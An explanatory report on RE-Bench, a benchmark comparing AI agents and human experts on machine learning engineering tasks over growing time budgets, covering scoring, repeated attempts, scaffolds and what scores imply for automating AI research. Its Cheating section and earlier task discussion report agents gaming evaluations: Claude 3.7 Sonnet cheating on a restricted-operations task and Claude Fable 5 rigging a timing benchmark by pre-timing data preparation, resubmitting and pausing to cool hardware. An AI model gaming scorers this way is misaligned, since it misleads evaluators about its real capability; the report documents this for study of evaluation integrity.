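# RE-Bench: how AI agents and human experts compare on machine learning research tasks as time budgets grow

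## What does RE-Bench test, and how is it scored?

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks on which AI agents and human experts try to score as high as they can. In the first results, from November 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field.

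METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) built the benchmark. The nonprofit measures what AI models can do on their own, particularly abilities that could become dangerous. One such ability is automating AI research, which means doing the work of the engineers and researchers who develop AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives some reasons for concern. AI progress could become too fast for human oversight, and a capable but untrusted AI assistant could quietly subvert the research people give it. Google DeepMind has therefore set a warning threshold at a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. It uses RE-Bench to judge how close its models are to that threshold.

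A line like that refers to human work, so the test needs human scores, which few benchmarks of AI research ability had in 2024. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later METR paper, point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people. RE-Bench gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks and scores them with the same automatic method. The account of METR's 2024 paper below is based on its abstract and later reports.

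An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it and act on the result. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. METR's own scaffold, Modular, is close to the bare minimum. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that it just lets the model run code repeatedly and see what happens. METR also tried AIDE, a scaffold that organises the work as a search through candidate programs. A RE-Bench score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse with a different scaffold.

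### The seven tasks

Each task comes with starting code whose performance can be measured, and the goal is to improve that performance as much as possible. METR designed each task to occupy an expert for about eight hours.

Two of the tasks are about speed. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) and must make it run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score depends on how long the script takes to fine-tune the model on 1,000 data points. In Optimize a Kernel, the participant writes a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor, to compute a prefix sum (a running total) over 100 billion randomly generated inputs.

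Three tasks are scored using loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, where lower is better. In Fix Embedding, a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside it, are in the wrong order. The task is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Restricted MLM Architecture involves building a masked language model, which fills in blanks in text, from a short list of permitted operations in PyTorch, a common programming library. The list excludes division and exponentiation, which the usual language model design relies on, so a standard solution will not work.

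Scaling Law Experiment is perhaps the closest of the seven tasks to ordinary research. The goal is to find the best way to divide a training run's 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations between a bigger model and longer training, using only experiments of less than 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a fiftieth of the size. The answer must also include a forecast of the loss that the big run will reach. The raw score is the loss under the submitted settings plus the error in the forecast.

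The remaining two tasks are scored by wins or solved problems. In Finetune GPT-2 for QA, the worker tries to turn the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a decent chatbot. Another language model, Llama-3 8B, judges the chatbot's answers against those of the original GPT-2 and of a GPT-2 that METR had fine-tuned on Stanford Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The score is the chatbot's average win rate. Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest involves no training. The worker writes prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve competition problems in the programming language Rust, and the score is the percentage of 175 held-out problems that GPT-3.5 solves.

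Published averages may not be comparable because they don't all include the same tasks. Google DeepMind leaves out the chatbot and Rust tasks, which need internet access. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also uses five tasks, but it drops Scaling Law Experiment and Restricted MLM Architecture. It drops the latter because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the task and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it. The automatic scorer cannot catch every indirect use of a forbidden operation. Two five-task averages may therefore have only three tasks in common.

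### The human attempts

The human data consist of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, whom METR told to get the highest score they could in that time. According to the paper's abstract, 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the strong reference solution METR had prepared for each task.

Binksmith and colleagues describe three sources of recruits. Some came through METR's professional network and had more than five years of highly relevant experience or had recently worked at places with strong machine learning research, such as Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Others were applicants for research jobs who had passed a coding test and a short trial task. The rest were graduate students from top machine learning programmes or with advisors in a relevant field. Scores at eight hours varied widely, with a median of 0.66 and a 90th percentile of 1.22, where 1 is the reference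 solution's score.

The experts could use AI tools, so, as Kwa and colleagues note, the human scores that agents are compared with may overstate what people do unaided. Those scores also come from only about ten attempts per task (71 over seven tasks), which is not many when skill varies this much.

### The normalised score

Seconds, loss and win percentages cannot go into one average as they stand. METR therefore converts each raw result to a normalised score, on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of the reference solution. Where a lower result is better, the formula is:

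normalised score = (start − result) ÷ (start − reference)

In a simplified example with invented numbers and a linear scale, a script takes 300 seconds at the start and the reference solution takes 150. An agent that cuts the time to 200 seconds saves 100 seconds, compared with the reference's 150, and scores 0.67. An agent that cuts it to 120 seconds scores 1.2. A score can exceed 1 because the reference may not be the best possible solution.

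The real speed tasks use the logarithm of the running time, so the 200-second script would score 0.58. Each halving of the time is worth the same amount, so a script that went from 300 seconds to 150 and then to 75 would score 1 and then 2. On the linear scale, the second halving would add only half a point, and a script that took no time at all would score only 2. Fix Embedding and Restricted MLM Architecture similarly use the logarithm of the amount by which the loss exceeds 1.5. This makes 1.5 a floor and gives more credit for the same improvement the closer the loss already is to it.

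Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an estimated maximum score for each of the seven tasks but doesn't say which maximum belongs to which task. The estimates are 1.25, 1.36, 1.48, 1.8, 1.81, 2.51 and 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Epoch AI treats that average as a theoretical limit, but the figures come from a forecasting survey by Binksmith and colleagues, where they are guesses at what a person could reach in a week. The survey's organisers put the maximum with no time limit at around 2.0. It therefore seems safer to read 1.82 as a rough guide to where scores will stop rising than as a hard cap.

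Because the ceilings are unequal, high scores on a few tasks can lift an agent's average above the reference level of 1 even if it falls well short on most tasks. For example, an agent that scored 2.5 on two tasks and 0.5 on the other five would average 1.07. The overall score of 1.13 that Epoch AI reports for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five tasks could likewise include weak results on some of them.

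METR's later work often reduces these scores to pass or fail. Kwa and colleagues count an agent's run as a success if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. These success rates differ from normalised scores, though both usually fall between 0 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that 97% of its runs reached the human average but doesn't indicate by how much they exceeded it.

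### Time budgets and best-of-k

The time budget is the total working time allowed on one task, which may be split across k independent attempts. The score for that budget is the highest score from those attempts (best-of-k).

For example, an agent with a 32-hour budget and a two-hour limit per attempt gets 16 attempts at each task. Every attempt begins with the original starting code and an empty memory, so the agent can't use what it discovered in earlier attempts. After the scorer marks all 16 results, the evaluator keeps the best score for each task, then averages those scores across tasks.

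For people, a 32-hour budget means four eight-hour attempts, again with only the best one counting. Nobody worked on a task for 32 hours. Since 61 experts made the 71 attempts, the four will mostly be by different people, so the human score at 32 hours is an estimate of the best result from four experts working eight hours each.

Repeated attempts help most when good results are possible but rare. A hypothetical agent with a 10% chance of an excellent result on each attempt has a 34% chance of at least one in four attempts and an 81% chance in 16. If the chance on a single attempt is p, the chance of at least one such result in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. An evaluator can therefore raise an agent's score by choosing how to divide the time budget into attempts, and the best division varies between agents. METR's top entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end of 2024 used 128 half-hour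 attempts, a total of 64 hours.

Keeping only an agent's best result is fair on most of these tasks, because the agent can measure its own results as it works, for example by timing a script. In their survey, Binksmith and colleagues accepted best-of-128 for RE-Bench but only single attempts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, because a programmer fixing a real bug does not normally have the hidden tests that decide whether the fix is right.

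Scaling Law Experiment has the same problem. The agent does not see its score, so it cannot tell which of its 16 answers is best, and an evaluator who picked the best one would be using information the agent did not have. Luck can also inflate the best score, since a single guess may land near the right settings by chance and 16 guesses are quite likely to include one that does. Google DeepMind averages the scores across attempts for this task, while Lifland and Jurkovic leave the task out.

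The highest score from a single batch of 16 attempts could be unusually high or low by chance. Google DeepMind, following METR's method, therefore runs each task 24 times and uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by sampling repeatedly from existing data. A computer draws 16 of the 24 scores at random, records the highest, and repeats this many times. The spread of those maxima gives the 95% confidence interval. For Scaling Law Experiment, the computer records the mean score instead of the highest.

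A bootstrap normally puts each score back before drawing the next. If RE-Bench does this, the best of the 24 runs appears in only about half of the samples, so one unusually high score can't determine the result alone, though it still has a large effect. No sample can contain a score higher than the best of the 24. If an agent produces a brilliant solution once in a hundred attempts, 24 runs will probably miss it, and the confidence interval won't reflect that possibility.

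## Why did agents lead at two hours and humans later?

Stanford HAI reports that the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the human experts at two hours but only half as high at 32 hours. Newer agents have since scored much higher, so these figures describe only those earlier agents.

Agents led at two hours partly because a typical expert had barely improved the starting code by then. The experts' median score was 0.12 at two hours and 0.66 at eight hours, according to Lifland and Jurkovic.

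The agents scored four times as high as the human experts at two hours, when the human median was only 0.12. That puts the agents at about 0.48, which is a lead of about 0.36 but still less than halfway to the reference solution. These figures are approximate because the published ratio compares averages, not medians. At 32 hours the experts scored only twice as high as the agents, but their lead was probably larger in absolute terms. According to Epoch AI, the highest score by any agent at the end of 2024 was 0.61. If the best agents scored about 0.6 at 32 hours, the experts scored about 1.2 and led by 0.6.

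Ratios are also sensitive to small changes when one of the scores is close to zero. If the experts had scored 0.06 at two hours, the agents' 0.48 would have been eight times as high, though the agents' lead would have grown by only 0.06. The ratio depends on the starting code too. If METR had supplied code 1.5 times as far from the reference solution, and everyone had ended up with the same programs, the agents would have scored 0.65 and the experts 0.41, a ratio of 1.6.

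### The early lead

Agents made far more attempts than human experts in the same two hours. On most RE-Bench tasks, participants can run a command that measures their current score. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, agents checked their scores at rates of 25.3 and 36.8 times an hour, while experts checked 3.4 times an hour. Over two hours, that comes to between 50 and 74 checks for an agent and about seven for a person.

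Agents also knew many techniques before they started. Stanford HAI notes, for example, that they could write custom GPU kernels in Triton, a programming language for graphics processors, more quickly than any human expert. An engineer who is good at training models may rarely write kernels and would have to look up the details, while a language model's training data probably includes many of them. The score on the kernel task depends on how fast the finished kernel runs, so writing one quickly helps mainly by leaving time to test more versions.

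FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose estimates Lifland and Jurkovic include, attributes a substantial part of the agents' performance to tweaking the initial parameters. An agent that tests 30 settings an hour will quickly find the easy improvements and quickly run out of them. After that, only a different design will raise the score.

The experts started slowly. Their median score rose by 0.06 an hour over the first two hours and by 0.09 an hour over the next six. They probably spent much of the first two hours reading the code and working out the task, and a half-finished rewrite doesn't raise the score until it runs. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark on which agents and people reproduce machine learning papers from scratch, also reports that people started slowly, and suggests they may have been "digesting the paper".

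### Why repeated attempts gain less and less

An agent's longer time budgets on RE-Bench mostly consist of more attempts, of which only the best counts. An invented example shows why this produces a plateau. Suppose a two-hour attempt has a 20% chance of scoring 0.8 and otherwise scores 0. The chance that all k attempts fail is 0.8<sup>k</sup>, so the expected best score is:

expected best = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8<sup>k</sup>)

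| Two-hour attempts | Total time | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 0.16 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 0.47 |
| 16 | 32 hours | 0.78 |
| 64 | 128 hours | 0.80 |

The first six extra hours add about 0.31 to the expected score. It takes another 24 hours to add roughly the same amount, and the 96 hours after that add only 0.02. The expected score can never pass 0.8 because no single attempt can.

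Agents' scores vary between attempts, and a rare excellent attempt can keep the average rising slowly for a long time. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a later test of a Chinese model, still predicts that agents will score meaningfully higher with larger total budgets. The 2024 agents were therefore improving more and more slowly, but had not necessarily reached a fixed limit.

A worker who keeps going can do much better than one who starts over, because each finding makes the next one easier to reach. Suppose a good solution needs three separate findings, and each has a 20% chance of turning up in any two-hour stretch. Someone who looks for them one at a time and keeps each one needs five stretches per finding on average, or 30 hours for all three. An agent that starts over every two hours has to make all three findings in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.8%, so it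 would need 125 attempts on average, or 250 hours.

This may explain the experts' gains up to eight hours, but it can't explain their later gains. Their scores beyond eight hours are also best-of-k, and they kept rising because the experts' results varied so much. The best of four random attempts typically falls at about the 84th percentile, and the 90th percentile score on RE-Bench was 1.22, nearly twice the median.

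The widening human lead between eight and 32 hours mainly shows that the best expert attempts were far better than the best agent attempts. It is weak evidence about whether a person uses a twentieth hour of work better than an agent does.

*PaperBench* has more direct evidence, because a similar crossover appeared there without any restarts. OpenAI's o1 model worked on a set of papers in continuous 36-hour runs, and people with or studying for a machine learning PhD worked on the same papers part-time over several weeks. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours.

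The *PaperBench* comparison somewhat favours the humans. It uses the best of three human attempts at each paper but the average of o1's three runs, and after the first week only the best of the three people continued. It also covers just four papers.

### Was the comparison fair?

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so a change of 0.7 on one task moves the average score by 0.1. That might be enough to reverse the narrow human lead at eight hours, and with other tasks the crossover could easily have come a few hours earlier or later. One unusual task is less likely to explain the two-hour gap, since a difference of 0.36 in the average is a total of about 2.5 points across the seven tasks. The small number of tasks matters more when comparing individual models. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advises against reading much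 into o3's weak result on five RE-Bench tasks.

The experts had also never seen the tasks before. An engineer at an AI company usually knows the code and can start improving it straight away, so the score of 0.12 probably understates what such a person does in two hours of normal work. METR limited this problem by matching experts to tasks in their own field. Lifland and Jurkovic add that RE-Bench tasks need little background knowledge and no familiarity with a large codebase. The agents were new to the code too, but they read much faster. Their early lead therefore seems real for small, unfamiliar jobs, but it might shrink or disappear on a project the human knows well. Unfamiliarity can't explain the human lead at longer budgets, because it put the humans at a disadvantage there too.

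METR also asked the experts to get a good score within two hours and then the best score they could by eight hours. METR acknowledges that this may have hurt both results, since people had to trade quick gains against slower strategies. They might have scored higher at two hours if that had been their only deadline, because they could have skipped the slower strategies, and they might have spent longer on planning if they'd had only the eight-hour deadline. The results may therefore slightly overstate the agents' lead at two hours and slightly understate the humans' lead at eight.

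No human attempt lasted longer than eight hours, so the 32-hour comparison is the least certain of the three. METR warns that the best of four attempts might not represent what people could do with more time. One expert working for 32 hours would keep everything learned on the first day and could run longer experiments. But that expert might be less skilled than the best of four, or might spend three more days on a bad idea. In their forecasting survey, Binksmith and colleagues guessed that a person could average a score of about 1.8 in a week, well above the roughly 1.2 for the best of four experts. If that guess is right, METR's method understates the human lead at 32 hours.

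The scaffold is the main uncertainty for the agents. *PaperBench* compares a basic scaffold with IterativeAgent, which prevents the model from stopping early and tells it to work in small steps. Switching to IterativeAgent raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their order. A change of that size on RE-Bench could move the crossover considerably. METR tried more than one scaffold in 2024, and the "best agents" are the best of the combinations it tested. Their scores are best read as a minimum for what those models could have done, so a better scaffold would have made the human lead smaller or delayed it.

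### What caused the plateau?

METR's choices suggest that an agent would not have done better with one long attempt than with many short ones, as it should have if the sampling method was holding it back. METR's top entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet used half-hour attempts, and it chose the same length for DeepSeek-V3 after a little experimentation and a look at other models' results. It would presumably have chosen longer attempts if they had worked better. o1's plateau on *PaperBench* supports the same conclusion, because that agent never had to start again. Sampling explains the shape of the RE-Bench curve, but evaluators relied on it partly because agents gained so little from working longer.

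Another possibility is that the models themselves couldn't manage a long project. If so, the plateau should persist under a different scaffold and disappear only with better models. Much of the *PaperBench* evidence fits this. All of the agents failed to plan how to use their limited time, and most models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early because they believed they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Forcing o1 to continue raised its score a lot, but extending its time limit from 12 to 36 hours then raised it only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

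METR saw a cruder failure in DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes repeated the same unsuccessful action a very large number of times. With 16 hours per task on RE-Bench, made up of 32 separate attempts, it did about as well as o1 did with one hour. Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model, then, but at a high price in time. (METR used longer attempts for o1, so the ratio of 16 to one is only a rough guide.)

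METR also allowed for an early plateau when it set limits on its other tests. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter explains that METR meant its limit of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to be high enough not to hold agents back. The commenter expects little benefit from raising it because agents seemed to plateau early, but concedes that this may be out of date. Some agents were still using time badly in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent never revised its approach although it had 110 hours left. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found no sign that longer runs gave better work across nine agents, but it did not vary the time limit experimentally.

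The third explanation is that the scaffolds gave models no good way to build on earlier work. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and the record of a long project soon exceeds that limit. If this is what held the agents back, the same model should keep making progress for longer once it can save its findings and look them up.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* with a scaffold called AiScientist. A coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents, which record their plans, results and failed experiments in shared files that later agents can read. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the average *PaperBench* score was 19.3% in the basic scaffold, 20.6% in IterativeAgent and 30.5% in AiScientist. IterativeAgent cost $27 per paper and AiScientist cost $16, so extra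 rounds of work alone can't explain the improvement.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the shared files contributed by removing them and keeping the rest of the system. The *PaperBench* score fell by 6.4 percentage points. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions, the share of attempts that earned a medal fell by 31.8 points. The biggest losses came in the later rounds, when agents were refining a program that already worked. The 2024 agents had stopped improving at this stage.

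This is good evidence that a scaffold can cause a plateau, but Chen and colleagues used models from well after 2024. Shared files help only if a model can understand its old notes and change its plan because of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview may not have been good enough at that to benefit much, in which case both the models and the scaffolds limited the agents' performance.

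## Do newer agents still fall behind when given more time?

Newer agents keep improving for much longer than 2024 agents did, and in two recent tests they did better with one long run than with several short ones. Their progress still slows as a run goes on. It isn't clear whether human experts would still overtake them, because the recent tests compare agents with fixed targets or existing expert solutions rather than with people working under the same time limit.

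### RE-Bench scores since 2024

The best published agent score on RE-Bench rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 in November 2025, when Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. This was close to the median forecast of 1.1 from a survey of 421 people, according to Epoch AI, which adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher on the same test.

Google's average covers only five of the seven tasks, but the improvement is still real. Gemini 3 Pro would have averaged 0.81 across all seven even if it had scored 0 on the two missing tasks.

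Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 means that it beat METR's reference solutions on average, but Google DeepMind found it "substantially below" the alert threshold for automated AI research. Both findings can be true because the threshold concerns the work of a whole research team, which is much harder to match than a reference solution to a one-day task. Similarly, the best of four human experts scored about 1.2 in 2024, but that doesn't show that one person could replace a team.

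Gemini 3 Pro's higher average comes mostly from two of the five tasks, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, where it scored roughly twice as high as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It scored about the same as them on the other three. Google DeepMind treats RE-Bench mainly as a way to identify models that are unlikely to speed up research much, based on low scores. A model that scores well might still fail at the rest of an AI researcher's job, because the tasks cover only a narrow part of it.

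Stanford AIMS Lab lists pass rates from METR's run logs for many more models. A pass means reaching the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The samples seem to be small. Opus 4.6's exact rate of 0.9744 matches 38 passes in 39 runs, and a rate of 0.35 could be seven passes in 20. So the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 means little, but the jump from 1% to 97% is far too large to be luck.

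Gemini 3 Pro could score 1.13 with a pass rate of only 35% because the pass rate counts every run, while for the score Google kept the best of 16 attempts on most tasks. If each attempt had a 35% chance of passing, 16 attempts would include at least one pass 99.9% of the time. In practice, the passes are probably concentrated on some tasks, which would make the best-of-16 results vary more from task to task.

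Opus 4.6 now almost always matches what an average expert achieves in a working day on these tasks. The table doesn't show how its score would change with more time, because it gives one number per model rather than separate results for two, eight and 32 hours. It also doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 has caught up with the best of four experts, the standard for the 32-hour comparison, because the pass mark is the average expert's score. The pass/fail version of RE-Bench is close to saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates strong models.

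### Time horizons

METR uses the same pass/fail results, along with those from other tests, to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to a model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis. The curve can be written as:

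chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, a model would complete 60% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is probably so wide because the model passes most of METR's tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%. Its 97% pass rate on RE-Bench is well above the 60% in the example, which may be because its true horizon is longer than 12 hours or because RE-Bench suits agents better than other tasks of the same length.

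A time horizon is different from returns to time, which is how much the score on a task rises when the time budget increases. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might need only 40 minutes for a task that takes a human expert 12 hours, and it might keep improving on other tasks after 12 hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon might fail at most long tasks and still raise its score on an open-ended one for days.

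Some researchers have nevertheless used these curves to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that Kwa and colleagues' data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give every agent a half-life. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing is exp(−(t ÷ s)<sup>κ</sup>), where s sets the timescale. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. One analysis estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Taken literally, this means the risk falls faster for people than for agents, which would fit the human lead at long time budgets in 2024.

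*Within-task hazards* argues that the curves can't support this reading, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% risk of failure in every hour, and half are easy, with a 10% risk. The overall risk is 30% in the first hour. By the fifth hour the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the risk across the remaining tasks is 13%, even though the risk on each task has not changed. Finding out whether the risk on a given task changes over time would require repeated runs of that task.

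### Cheating

Some high scores may come from cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reliably cheated on Restricted MLM Architecture, passed only 3% of its runs in Stanford's table, a lower rate than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If METR counted runs with cheating as failures, that may partly explain the low rate.

Best-of-k scoring makes undetected cheating more harmful. If an agent successfully uses an exploit in 5% of its attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will do so. If that attempt scores highest, the evaluator keeps it.

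In a 2026 test much like RE-Bench's speed tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, as fast as possible on one graphics processor. It started from the record program, which took 1.98 seconds. Fable made training 22% faster by the test's own timing, but after an audit removed the cheating, the improvement in its best run was 7.6%.

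The legitimate part of Fable's gain was still a new record. Fable trained on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, a method people had already used on a larger image dataset but not in this contest. The rest of the gain came from gaming the timing, such as by preparing the data before the clock started, resubmitting the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine, and pausing for 60 seconds to let the processor cool. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the timing, though less often, and neither could beat the record program.

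Fable often turned to these methods late in a run. In one case, it declared its work complete with half of its token budget left, and came up with the cooling pause only after the scaffold prompted it to continue. A longer time budget can therefore raise an agent's score by giving it time to cheat after it runs out of legitimate ideas.

Evaluators can limit the damage from cheating. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Tampering with the scorer never raised a score, because the scorer ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own copy of the checking code. The final tests also used cases that the agents could not see. On most RE-Bench tasks, by contrast, an agent can check its score to find out which exploits succeed.

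### What happens in long runs

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the ByteDance Seed research team, measures returns to time directly. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics and games, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. Five models made three 12-hour runs per task, with these average scores out of 100:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
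| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

All five models were still improving after eight hours, but slowly. Opus 4.8 had about three-quarters of its final score after two hours and gained only 0.4 points in the last two. The averages closely follow the curve:

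score = ceiling ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time the agent has spent working, m is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and b sets how sharply the score rises. In the time-horizon formula, which resembles this one turned around, t is instead how long the task takes a person. Runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks followed the same kind of curve. Progress on individual tasks is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

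Each score is the best reached so far, so it can't fall, and some of the rise could come from luck over many tries. *EdgeBench* therefore compares continuing with restarting. Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour attempts that started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1. This is a change from 2024, when agents seemed to gain little from working longer on the same attempt.

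Cole and colleagues found a similar result with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. A full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than whichever of two half-length runs did better on test cases the agent could see. It still scored 3.4 points higher when the better half-length run was chosen with hindsight. Google's method of giving an agent 16 two-hour attempts may therefore understate what the newest agents could do with 32 hours.

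Part of the change is that newer models learn more from each result. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks where models began at similar levels, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Later models didn't always submit more versions, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best.

More memory helps too, though it doesn't remove the slowdown. When Opus 4.8 could take in a million tokens of text at once instead of 200,000, it scored 5.8 points higher at two hours and 4.4 points higher at 12. If agents slowed late in a run mainly because they lacked memory, the advantage should have grown with time. The scaffold already let the agent keep notes and files, which may explain why the advantage didn't grow. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that keeps a record of unsolved problems, and increasing its time from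 24 to 48 hours raised its medal rate on a benchmark from 70.7% to 76.0%.

Agents also plan around the time limit, which makes any curve of score against time harder to interpret. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the full time to the full time, which was 4 to 18 hours depending on the task. For OpenAI's models, each doubling of the limit added about 5 points. For Anthropic's, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

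Within a single run, however, progress slowed. On two tasks where Cole and colleagues tracked the score over time, it rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and by 2 in the last. The deadline helps explain why longer runs can still score higher. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Being told it had more time apparently led it to choose a more ambitious approach. An agent that makes 16 separate two-hour attempts has no such reason to start on a slow approach.

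Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, so their tasks leave unusually large room for improvement. The benefit of extra time might shrink sooner on RE-Bench, where the best agents are already much closer to the estimated maximum.

None of this shows how people would do with the same hours. *EdgeBench* estimates the experts' time on its tasks, an average of 57.2 hours, but doesn't give expert scores to compare with the agents'. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) compares agents with expert work more directly. The benchmark has 100 open-ended research problems from 23 fields, and an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both passed the expert solutions within the first two hours on average, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

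That result is impressive, but the expert solutions are existing methods, not what a person produced in 12 hours. An expert who started from the same code and knew the score to beat might also have improved on them. The agents overtook these solutions early, but that doesn't show how much they gained in the other ten hours.

All these benchmarks give the agent a score to raise. Long runs have been less productive when the goal was to answer a research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

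## What do the results say about automating AI research?

A low RE-Bench score is stronger evidence that a model can't automate AI research than a high score is that it can. A model that could do the whole job should do well on seven small parts of it, so Google DeepMind treats low scores as a sign that automation is unlikely. A model with high scores might still fail at the rest of the job, which RE-Bench doesn't test.

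A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator got the model to perform as well as it can. Chen and colleagues' scaffold raised Gemini 3 Flash's *PaperBench* score by more than half, so a poor scaffold could make a capable model look harmless. A low score also doesn't rule out partial automation, since a model that is bad at writing GPU kernels might still save researchers a lot of time by finding bugs.

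According to Epoch AI, a high RE-Bench score isn't enough to show that an agent can automate AI research. The tasks tend to be "clean", with good feedback and little work going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a top RE-Bench score typically requires changing about 250 lines, in files that contain about 500.

These two positions are compatible. People disagree mainly about how far a model with a top RE-Bench score would still be from automating AI research. The most detailed estimate of this gap is a forecast that starts from RE-Bench.

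### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic's accompanying forecast estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Under this definition, people could still choose the experiments.

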